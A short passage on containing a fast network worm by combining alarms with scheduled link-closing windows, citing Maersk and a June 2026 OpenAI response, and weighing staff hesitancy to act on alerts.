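Containing the fast worm requires both the alarm and the schedule. The alarm alone comes too late, as it did at Maersk, and the schedule alone only delays the crossing until the next connection window. With both, staff have time to cancel that window before the worm can use it.

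The calculation assumes that staff act on the alarm. They may hesitate, because acting on a false alarm can stop useful work and they may not know what else will stop when the link closes. OpenAI's responders let their test continue after the alert in June 2026. A company whose links close every night already knows that it can manage without them for almost a day, so cancelling one window is a smaller step than cutting a link that has never been closed. The company would need a separate test to find out whether it could cope with weeks of isolation.
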